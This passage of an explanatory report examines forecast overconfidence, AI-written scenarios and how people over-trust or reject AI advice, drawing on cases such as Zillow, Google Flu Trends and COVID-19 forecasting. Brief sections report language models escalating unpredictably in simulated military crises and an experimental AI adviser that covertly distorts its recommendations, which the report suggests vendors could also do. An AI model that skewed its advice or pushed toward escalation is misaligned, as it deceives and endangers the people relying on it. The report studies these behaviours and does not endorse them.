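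RCP8.5 assumed a large population, slow technical progress and heavy use of coal. It was also the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so it was easy to mistake for what would happen if nothing changed. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that experts, policymakers and the media had turned an unlikely, high-risk future into the expected one. They wrote that the world would generally have to burn five times as much coal by the end of the century to reach it.

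Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They calculated that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of RCP8.5, and that it was the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied on uncertain estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil-fuel emissions were heading below the pathway. Others defend RCP8.5 as a stress test, because thawing soils and weaker carbon sinks could push concentrations higher than emissions alone imply, and because strong warming is easier for modelers to distinguish from natural variation. In its 2021 report, the UN panel considered emissions as high as RCP8.5 unlikely given changes in the energy sector, but didn't rule out concentrations that high.

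These defences support different uses. An engineer can use RCP8.5 to check whether a sea wall would survive an extreme case, because that check needs only a future that could happen. RCP8.5 would inflate an economist's estimate of expected damage, which needs a likely future. The pathway is the same in both cases, so researchers have to state why they chose it.

### Scenarios written by AI

Many of the foresight practitioners surveyed by the OECD and World Economic Forum use AI to develop scenarios, but much less is known about how good those scenarios are.

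Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, compared how simulated agents and people used the Futures Wheel, a method in which participants list the direct consequences of a change, then the consequences of those, and finally the effects on society. The exercise covered four AI products, including a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app for assisted dying. Agents run by a language model did the exercise 30 times for each product. Forty-two experts and 42 laypeople also did it, each working alone, and some could ask an AI for ideas.

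The agents produced 21 to 32 risks per product that raters considered systemic, meaning that they would spread through society. Experts produced two to seven, and laypeople four to ten. The comparison was uneven because the agents had thirty runs while the people worked alone, and foresight teams normally work in groups. With AI help, experts produced 23–32 risks of any kind per product, up from 7–17, but raters still considered many of those too narrow to be systemic.

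The study measured opinions of the risks, since nobody yet knows which will happen. Other experts rated the likelihood of the agents' risks at an average of between 3.6 and 3.8 out of five. Many of these risks are chains of events. In one, lawsuits over AI avatars overload courts worldwide, which delays justice and erodes public trust. The conjunction effect would lead raters to overestimate the likelihood of such chains, though the study didn't test this.

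Seven senior specialists reviewed 85 of the risks the agents listed. They found the lists broad and useful as a starting point, but added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One specialist asked whether the school or the police would ever find out if a child told a toy about abuse. Another expected a grey market in drugs to grow around the assisted-dying app. The specialists also doubted some of the causal claims, such as that griefbots could make social cohesion collapse.

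The agents' lists are also repetitive. Of the 21 risks for companion chatbots, 13 mention health or healthcare. Three of them are almost the same risk, that worsening mental health will burden health services, even though the team had already removed duplicates. Some repetition is natural for a product that people use for emotional support, but a planner who counted 21 risks would overestimate how varied they were.

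Experiments with fiction have had similar results. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike. Similarity is a particular problem for scenarios, because a set of similar futures is a poor test of a plan, however well each one is written. Nobody seems to have directly measured how often AI-written scenarios miss the surprises that later matter.

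A scenario exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to work through possibilities, and officials who only receive finished AI-written scenarios may miss that benefit, even if the scenarios are good. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares using AI this way to having a language model write one's essay. The result may be excellent, but the person who typed the prompt has skipped the thinking.

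In a military crisis, AI-written scenarios could also change what leaders do. Some scholars of nuclear strategy fear that generative AI will lead planners to treat exploratory scenarios as guides to action. If a system repeatedly produced stories in which a naval exercise leads to a nuclear strike, planners might start to treat that ending as likely and put forces on alert. The adversary might then take the alert as preparation for an attack and respond in kind, which would seem to confirm the story. The scholars add that historians write more about wars than about crises that ended peacefully, so a model trained on their work may describe escalation too often.

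Some experimental evidence supports the concern about escalation. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models play the leaders of eight invented countries. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now old, and the experiment had no human leaders who could reject the advice. The later steps of the argument, in which planners absorb the stories and adversaries react, rest on reasoning and fictional examples. Other scholars expect AI's detached analysis to help leaders see a crisis from an adversary's point of view and find ways out. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, players who received AI recommendations delayed their decisions to examine the reasoning.

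## How overconfident have model-based predictions been in practice?

AI forecasters are too new to have a record that runs through a recession or a pandemic. Older forecasting methods have one, and their stated ranges were usually too narrow, especially when conditions were changing fast. The degree of overconfidence varied widely. Across models of COVID-19 deaths, the 95% intervals contained between 31% and 93% of outcomes. Two of the best-known failures, Google Flu Trends and Zillow's home-buying programme, came with no stated probability of error.

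### Economists' probabilities

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists to divide 100% among several ranges for growth and inflation, such as putting 40% on inflation between 2.5% and 2.9%. The Irish Times (2024) reports on *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. The economists were 53% confident of being right but were right only 23% of the time. When they claimed to be 100% sure, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

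The ranges are narrow, so a hit rate of 23% is not bad in itself. An economist who had given a 23% probability to the range she thought most likely would have been well calibrated.

Economists' overconfidence seems to depend on how far ahead they forecast. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed divided economists' squared errors by the variance they had stated, using surveys from 1982 to 2022. This ratio should average one if the stated variances are accurate. For forecasts one to two years ahead, it was between two and four. If the errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of two means that a stated 95% interval contains the outcome 83% of the time, and a ratio of four means 67%. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below one, so the economists were slightly underconfident.

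The evidence of long-range overconfidence is solid only for forecasts of output growth more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the margin of error always included one, the value that indicates no overconfidence, so the apparent overconfidence could be chance. But the economists were slow to acknowledge new uncertainty about inflation. Between 2020 and 2022, most of them raised their inflation forecasts sharply, while the average uncertainty they stated hardly rose.

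Outsiders can do these calculations because the survey's data, including the full probability distributions, are public (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022, *Surveys of Professionals*). Checking how often economists' beliefs have been right requires other sources, because the distributions show only the beliefs themselves. Nobody can calculate what the errors cost, since the central bankers and firms that read the survey also use many other sources.

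### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, used Google searches to estimate how much flu was circulating. Its estimates described the present, but they came out one to two weeks before the official American figures, so health departments could use them as an early warning. According to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, Google's engineers compared each of 50 million common search queries with official data on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. Google initially reported that its estimates were 97% accurate.

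That figure describes how well the estimates matched the official data during the seasons Google had examined, not the probability that next week's estimate will be close. With 50 million candidate queries, some will match the flu season only because people type them in winter.

The system then missed the first American wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google recalibrated the model that September using data from the pandemic, and it tracked the second wave better. But in the fairly severe winter of 2012–13, it greatly overestimated flu levels and placed the peak three weeks too late. The usual explanation is that heavy news coverage led healthy people to search for flu.

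Statisticians call this kind of problem *distribution shift*, where the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. The model was trained on how people searched during ordinary winters, and in 2009 and 2012 they searched differently. Recalibrating it after the 2009 failure corrected that error but did not prevent the one in 2012.

Google published a single Flu Trends estimate for each week, without a range, so nobody can calculate how often the true value fell inside one. Researchers used the estimates in their own work, and *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) describes such search-based systems as surrogates for doctors' reports. No one seems to have measured the medical consequences of the errors. Google never explained why it ended the service.

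*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that Google Flu Trends probably doesn't deserve its bad reputation, because the best-known critique followed an anomalous season with much larger errors than before. This is a fair defence of its average accuracy, but health departments need less help in an average winter. With a range based on past errors, they would at least have known that the estimates could be wrong. Search data can support such ranges. In *Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States*, a later model's 95% intervals contained 91% of outcomes one week ahead and 89% two weeks ahead.

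### Zillow

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. When it closed the programme in November 2021, Zillow (2021) said on its earnings call that the plan had depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. The company had tested this against historical data and in many simulations, and had then told investors that its result per home should stay within two percentage points of breaking even.

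Zillow made 5.76% per home in the second quarter of 2021, but expected to lose between 5% and 7% per home in the fourth quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said prices had moved in both directions by much more than the company had modelled as possible.

Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million. It expected to lose another $240–265 million on homes, plus $175–230 million in costs from closing its home-buying business, bringing the total to about $720–800 million. The company also cut about a quarter of its staff, which Michigan Public (2021) put at more than 6,400.

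Buying thousands of homes could average out Zillow's errors about individual homes, but not its error about the whole market. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each price forecast has a typical error of 10% from features of the home, such as a damp basement, and another 5% from uncertainty about the whole market. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter. Across that many, the first error averages out to about 10% / √9,680 = 0.1%, but the second stays at 5%. A target of plus or minus 2% would then be much too tight, however good the company was at valuing individual homes.

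Growth in home sales did slow sharply. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures for homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, roughly the range Zillow was buying. Sales in May 2021 were 48% higher than a year earlier, but growth then fell to about 3%. This is distribution shift again, since the training data for a model built on earlier years included neither the pandemic freeze nor the boom that followed.

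Zillow was also short of renovation workers, so it held homes for longer and was more exposed to price changes. Only about 10% of serious sellers accepted its offers, and owners were presumably more likely to accept when Zillow had overvalued their home. If so, its errors were worse on the homes it bought than on all the homes it valued, and a test on historical sales would not have shown this.

Zillow's larger rival, Opendoor, did about as badly. It wrote down $573 million a year later, and the two companies' write-downs per home were nearly identical, according to a calculation in *One Year Later* (2022).

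Zillow gave investors a target range but no probability that the result would fall within it, so the range wasn't a prediction interval. The simulations behind it had apparently ruled out what happened. Barton told investors that it would be naive to assume such extraordinary events wouldn't happen again, instead of blaming them, adjusting the models and carrying on.

### Model-land

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) gives a general explanation of such failures. Model-land is a hypothetical world in which the model is perfect, or its imperfections are known exactly. An analyst in model-land can run 10,000 simulations, find that wheat ends above €300 in 2,000 of them, and report a 20% chance. But 20% is the chance of a high price only if the model is right. To estimate the overall chance, she also needs the chance that the model is inadequate and the chance of a high price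 in that case, as with the export ban in the earlier wheat forecast.

Running more simulations makes the 20% more precise but gives no information about the other two figures. Thompson and Smith add that a Big Surprise, their term for when something the model can't represent turns out to matter, invalidates the old probability. The analyst can't just update it, because the assumption behind it no longer holds.

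*Structural error* is a mistake in the form of the model, such as a missing cause or a wrong equation, rather than a badly estimated number. For example, suppose an epidemic has 1,000 cases a week, growing by 30% a week. A model that assumes steady growth predicts about 2,860 weekly cases in four weeks. Allowing for growth rates between 25% and 35% gives a range from about 2,440 to 3,320. But if people get frightened and stay at home, so that growth stops after the first week, there will be 1,300. No growth rate in the range would produce that number, because the model leaves out how people respond to the epidemic.

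*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) covers 28 models of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Only seven of them explicitly assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

Structural error differs from distribution shift, though the two often occur together. A model can have the wrong form from the start and still fit the data, as the epidemic model did while people were behaving normally, until a shift exposes the error.

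Errors in the starting data are easier to handle than errors in a model's equations. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, a tiny error in today's measurements can grow into a completely different forecast (the butterfly effect). Forecasters deal with this by running the model from many slightly different starting points. Thompson and Smith describe a counterpart, the *hawkmoth effect*, in which slightly wrong equations eventually produce very wrong probabilities even from perfect starting data. Varying the starting points doesn't help when the equations are wrong. An analyst can try a range of values for an unknown growth rate, but nobody knows how to assign probabilities to every equation that might be right.

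Every model has some structural error, but the hawkmoth effect doesn't establish how soon its forecasts will go wrong. Thompson and Smith accept that an imperfect model may give useful forecasts for quite a long time. Whether a model is good enough for a particular decision is therefore partly an empirical question, which requires checking its forecasts against what happened.

### Testing the reply on COVID-19

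Forecasters can respond to Thompson and Smith in two practical ways. They can combine models with different structures, so that one model includes what another leaves out. They can also base the width of their intervals on past errors instead of the model's own calculations. Those errors have every kind of cause, including structural mistakes, so the intervals allow for whatever has gone wrong before.

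The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested both. It collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and combined them into an ensemble, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used in its public communications. The Hub also ran a deliberately simple baseline, which predicted that the latest weekly number would stay the same and based its uncertainty range on past weekly changes.

Cramer and colleagues checked forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead in the 50 states, from April 2020 to October 2021. The last column compares each forecast's error with the baseline's, using the weighted interval score, for which lower is better.

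| Forecast of deaths | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Error relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| UMass-MechBayes, highest coverage | 93% | 0.63 |
| Ensemble | 90% | 0.61 |
| Baseline | 88% | 1.00 |
| IHME-SEIR | 59% | 0.79 |
| UCLA-SuEIR, lowest coverage | 31% | 1.37 |

Half of the 26 models other than the ensemble and the baseline had coverage of 77% or less. All but two of the 26 had lower coverage than the baseline, although the baseline used no knowledge of epidemics. This strongly supports using past errors to set interval widths. A good forecast also needs predictions close to the outcome, however. IHME-SEIR's intervals were far too narrow, but its overall error was lower than the baseline's because its predictions were closer.

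Combining the models into an ensemble also reduced overconfidence. The typical model's 95% intervals fell about 17 percentage points short of their stated coverage, compared with five points for the ensemble, which had the lowest error of all.

Thompson and Smith doubt that combining imperfect models yields a meaningful probability, and the Hub's method for its case ensemble illustrates one reason. The Hub used the median of the models' lower ends as the lower end of the combined interval, and did the same for the upper end. If three models give intervals of 90–110, 190–210 and 290–310, the combined interval is 190–210, which is as narrow as each of the originals even though none of them overlap. This method discards extreme forecasts and usually improves the central estimate, but the combined interval doesn't necessarily widen when the models disagree.

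Keeping the disagreement between models can also make a forecast's interval too broad to be much use to a hospital. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* describes forecasts in which one very uncertain model made the interval for Victoria extremely broad in March 2022. The observed peaks did stay inside the intervals in the examples the paper shows.

Average coverage can also hide poor coverage in the weeks that matter most. If an interval contains the outcome 95% of the time in nine weeks out of ten and only 45% of the time in the tenth, the average is still 90%. During the steepest part of some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals for deaths contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In other waves, such as those in Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained the outcome at least 95% of the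 time but were very wide. Cramer and colleagues caution against judging models on these periods alone, since that would favour a model that always predicted a dramatic change.

Forecasts of cases did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) analysed 9.7 million case forecasts and found that 95% intervals contained the outcome less than half the time while cases were rising in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The ensemble was overconfident too. In its last published forecasts, from December 2021, the actual number fell outside the interval in most places, even one week ahead. The CDC then stopped posting case forecasts.

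Deaths were easier to predict than cases because they follow cases by several weeks, so most models of deaths could use reported cases as a warning. Models of cases had no equally good signal. The baseline always predicted no change, yet it beat most teams when cases were rising or falling, only because its range was wider than theirs.

The Hub also tried giving more weight to models that had done well before, but this didn't beat the simple median, probably because the models had short records and teams came and went. One team, LNQ-ens1, had good coverage throughout its record, but it stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

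Human forecasters were overconfident too. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* compared 2021 forecasts from a crowd of people and an ensemble of models. For both, the 90% intervals for cases contained 69% of outcomes.

Combining models and checking their past errors corrected much of the overconfidence on average, but not when an epidemic changed in a way that few models anticipated. A flaw in a model's structure doesn't show up in its past errors until it has made some forecasts wrong.

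The Hub disclosed far more than Google or Zillow. It published every forecast and its intervals in a standard format, so anyone could score them. Its descriptions of the teams' methods were brief and uneven, so Lopez and colleagues couldn't establish why LNQ-ens1 had done so well. The forecasts were meant to help officials plan staffing and medical supplies, and some people used them to judge their personal risk. Neither evaluation estimates the effects of the misses. But the CDC could see within weeks that the intervals were failing and withdraw the forecasts. It could not have done this if the teams had published single numbers.

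### Why weather forecasting is the favourable case

Weather forecasters also work with imperfect equations, but they find out much sooner when their stated uncertainty is wrong. A weather centre typically runs its model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in 40 of 50 runs, the raw forecast is an 80% chance of rain. The centre can then check how often it rained after such forecasts and correct the percentage.

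Thompson and Smith call this a "weather-like" task because the same system repeatedly makes the same kind of forecast. One forecast every six hours for five years gives about 7,300 forecasts. They aren't fully independent, because one storm affects many of them, but there are enough to find a consistent error. Zillow's programme bought thousands of homes, but over very few market movements. It lasted about 42 months, which contain only seven to 14 separate periods of the length it needed to forecast.

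Weather forecasters also have an unusually stable subject. The physics of the atmosphere doesn't change from year to year, and a forecast doesn't alter a storm's course, whereas an alarming forecast can alter the course of an epidemic because people who read it may stay at home. Weather centres have also published their forecast scores for decades, so outsiders can see which forecasts deserve trust.

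These conditions suit machine learning too. The European weather centre has run a machine-learning ensemble alongside its physics-based one since July 2025, and the American weather service introduced its own that December. Developers trained the European system on decades of past weather, using a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises both a spread that is too narrow and one that is too wide. The centre can score both of its systems every day against the same observations. The machine-learning system remains vulnerable to distribution shift, because a record heatwave may be unlike anything in its training data.

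Even with stable physics and a long record, forecast probabilities can be poor in some places, as they were in the European centre's raw rain forecasts for Niamey. But that failure was easy to find, and a statistical correction can improve such forecasts.

Thompson and Smith class forecasting the hottest day of 2099 at an Oxford college as "climate-like", even though it concerns the weather, because nobody can build up a record of such forecasts before relying on one. A scenario for 2045 has no such record either. By the same standard, a daily forecast of the oil price is weather-like, even though markets are less stable than the atmosphere. An AI forecaster that answers hundreds of short questions a month also builds up a useful record, but a new underlying model can make the old results a poor guide.

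For tasks without a track record, Thompson and Smith recommend asking experts whether a model is adequate for the decision, and setting it aside if it isn't, even if no better model exists. They have tried this with the START Network, a group of aid agencies that takes up to 72 hours to decide whether to release money after an alert. For a heatwave in Pakistan, forecasts were reasonably reliable several days ahead, leaving enough time to act. Thompson and Smith expect forecasts of some other hazards to contain almost no useful information, and would advise the agencies to decide on social, economic and practical grounds instead.

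## Do people over-trust what models tell them?

An overconfident forecast can do harm when readers don't discount it, and in laboratory experiments many don't. In one experiment, people who asked a chatbot for help with a puzzle followed its wrong answers about four times in five, and having access to the chatbot made them more confident. There are fewer experiments with forecasts, and their results are less alarming. In one, people gave AI advice about as much weight as a human expert's, and in another, even a deliberately poor assistant seemed to make people's forecasts more accurate. People also ignore algorithms that would have helped them, so decision-makers can err by trusting too little as well as too much.

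### The two errors of automation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, as the grain buyer in the earlier example does when she cancels a reserve purchase. An *omission error* is overlooking something because the system didn't flag it, such as a coming export ban missing from an AI's list of risks. The buyer could catch the commission error by checking the forecast, but a list that omits the ban gives her no claim about it to check.

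Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and other psychologists studied both errors in the 1990s, using simulated flight tasks. People with an automated aid missed events it failed to report. They also followed its wrong recommendations when reliable instruments contradicted them. People who did the same monitoring without the aid performed better.

Medical researchers then looked for the same errors among clinicians. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues proposed counting *negative consultations*, in which a clinician has the right answer, consults a computer and switches to a wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of negative consultations ranged from 6% to 11% in various medical fields. It also cites a 2017 review, which calculated that wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%.

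In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but the rate of negative consultations was about 7%. Some of those reversals would probably have happened anyway, since an expert's estimate of the same image can change over two weeks. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so the number is unknown.

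An experiment with ChatGPT produced something close to an omission error. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to list the steps for organising events such as a staff retreat or a camping trip. They offered each person a plan written by ChatGPT, after deleting a key step from it. People who used these plans gave more detailed answers but failed to check the plans thoroughly and missed key information, even though they had read a notice that such systems can make mistakes and the most complete plan for each event earned $10. Careless people may have been more likely to use the plans. But in a second experiment the researchers chose at random who saw a plan, and seeing one raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

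This task resembles scenario work more than most laboratory tasks do. A planner who starts from an AI's list of risks can easily mistake a long list for a complete one. The specialists who reviewed the AI-written risk lists described earlier found 19 missing risks, but their job was to look for faults.

### Weight of advice

A reader can follow a numerical forecast partway. Psychologists measure how far with the *weight of advice*:

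weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a grain buyer expects wheat to cost €240 a tonne, an AI forecast puts it at €300, and she revises her estimate to €264. Her weight of advice is (264 − 240) / (300 − 240) = 0.4. She would score 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it.

The measure works badly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had said €241 and the buyer had moved to €243, her weight would be 3. Researchers therefore often limit the weights to between 0 and 1 or leave out such cases.

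Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. In another study they cite, family doctors moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk.

A high weight isn't necessarily over-trust. If the errors of the buyer and the AI are independent and average zero, the weight that minimises her squared error is:

best weight on advice = (her typical error)² / ((her typical error)² + (the AI's typical error)²)

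If her typical error is €60 and the AI's is €30, the best weight to give the AI's forecast is 3,600 / (3,600 + 900) = 0.8, so her 0.4 was too low. If the errors are swapped, the best weight is 0.2 and her 0.4 was too high. She needs both the AI's record and her own to know whether she is giving its forecasts too much or too little weight.

### When the AI is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong.

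In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask the AI. The other three experiments also measured accuracy. In those, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
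|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups with no money at stake, access to the AI cut accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people must have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

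Study 2 also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. With money at stake, people without AI averaged 38 and got 33% right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with AI averaged 74 and got 17% right. Under the payment rule, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. It therefore made sense for someone who felt 74% sure to answer, and the mistake was being overconfident. On these averages, a person with AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, and a person without it about 8 cents.

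Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reluctance to say "I don't know" can't be sensible delegation because the AI's advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that the experiment was set up to give them mostly wrong advice. Trusting an AI on this subject was reasonable, since chatbots can answer many questions about films and the team found that newer models often answered five of the experiment's six questions correctly. The results show the harm such trust can do when the AI is wrong, but not how often people trust AI more than they should. The team also notes that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

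In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The study used a chatbot, built on GPT-4o, that was right about half the time. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

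In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

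Even this unreliable chatbot helped on average. If it was right on half of the puzzles, people with access to it solved about 51% of them, five points more than people without it. On these figures, it would have done more good than harm as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming people used it in the same way. But people's confidence rose by 12 points, from 65 to 77, more than twice the gain in accuracy. Confidence also didn't fall significantly among people who happened to see more wrong answers from the chatbot.

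### Experiments with forecasts

People may treat forecasts differently from puzzle answers, because they can work out the price of the ball and see that the chatbot is wrong, but they can't yet check a forecast of next year's wheat price.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people on a university course play city managers. In each round, players read about a municipal problem and made a forecast, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive. They then saw a recommendation and made a final forecast. The researchers had set all the recommended numbers in advance, but labelled them as coming from the organisation's own AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

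Across all players, the weight on advice was 0.65 for the organisation's AI (95% interval 0.42 to 0.79), 0.55 for the human expert (0.37 to 0.71) and 0.55 for the personal AI. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone also got advice from the sources in the same order, with a different task for each source, so even a real difference could be due to the tasks.

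Averaging the weights for each player, then across players, reverses the ranking, giving 0.38 for the organisation's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. The pooled figure gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the player's first forecast. For example, suppose one player ignores advice that is 10 away from her forecast, and another moves 80 towards advice that is 100 away. Their average weight is 0.4, but their pooled weight is 0.79. A headline weight of 0.65 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

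Players may have relied on AI too little in some rounds. When two AI recommendations appeared together late in the game, players' final forecasts missed by 30.3 on average, while a simple average of the two recommendations would have missed by 25.0. This comparison uses only one round per player, so it is weak evidence.

The game also tested whether an adviser could improve decisions by distorting its own advice. If the personal AI's number was 50 too high, the organisation's AI recommended a number 50 too low, without telling the players. Players missed by an average of 24.9 with the distortion and 30.3 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers could set the offset exactly only because they knew the outcomes. But a vendor that expects customers to consult ChatGPT as well, or to discount its advice, has a similar reason to distort its forecasts. Its published numbers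 would then not be its best estimates. A buyer should ask whether the vendor adjusts its forecasts for how it expects readers to react.

In a larger trial, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six real forecasting questions whose answers nobody yet knew, and they could consult a chatbot. One group's chatbot was prompted to follow the habits of superforecasters, and another's to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

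Both stronger chatbots made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. One question with extreme results distorted the comparison. Without it, the good chatbot improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%.

If people had copied a bad forecaster, they should have done badly. They didn't, so either they filtered out some of its exaggeration, or its forecasts were better than their own despite its instructions. This is reassuring about average accuracy, but an average over several questions can hide a serious failure on one of them. Everyone had some AI help, so the trial also doesn't show how people with a poor assistant compare with people who have none. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign that the chatbots harmed the crowd's combined forecast by making individual forecasts more alike.

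The evidence on foresight is less direct. Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight*, gave 252 professionals 90 minutes to propose new versions of a vacuum cleaner. Three of the four groups began by imagining the manufacturer's next ten years, one without AI and two with ChatGPT. Three experts then scored the proposals from 3 to 9.

| Group | Average score |
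|---|---|
| No foresight exercise, no AI | 5.10 |
| Foresight exercise, no AI | 6.25 |
| Foresight exercise, 5–15 exchanges with ChatGPT | 7.20 |
| Foresight exercise, 16 or more exchanges with ChatGPT | 5.35 |

Moderate users also spent the longest on the task, 61 minutes on average, compared with 45 for heavy users. Cristofaro and colleagues conclude that heavy use replaces thinking, and some participants' comments support this. But the researchers assigned people to the heavy-use group and required them to have at least 16 exchanges. People who pad out a conversation to reach a quota may do worse for that reason alone. The researchers also chose the cut-off by inspecting graphs from a small pilot. The experiment measured the quality of product ideas, so it can't show whether heavy users believed anything they should have doubted.

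### Why people also reject good advice

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described *algorithm aversion*. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after seeing both make the same mistake.

This reaction is a particular problem for probability forecasts. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance still fail to happen one time in ten, so a minister who drops a forecaster after its first miss may well drop a good one.

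Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. People gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The effect was weaker among professionals who made forecasts regularly. They gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

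The two findings are compatible because people can trust an algorithm at first and turn against it once they see it fail. Shaw and Nave add that people often prefer algorithms for structured tasks. Their own participants varied widely. In the second experiment, about a third used the chatbot once or never.

AI advice can also lower people's confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School. After a short conversation, each person predicted how much money another player had given them and rated their confidence in the prediction. They then saw an estimate labelled as AI, which the researchers had deliberately set above or below the prediction. People were less confident afterwards, especially if they rejected the estimate.

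Timing probably explains why confidence fell in this experiment but rose in others where people used AI. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had committed to an answer before they saw that the AI disagreed, while many people in the film and puzzle experiments had no settled answer when they asked for help. Officials may therefore become too sure of an AI forecast if they receive it before forming a view, or come to doubt a sound judgment if they receive it afterwards. However, Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence may have come from answering the same question twice.

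Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Taking advice when unsure is sensible if the advice is informative, but this estimate wasn't.

### What shifts people towards over-reliance or under-use

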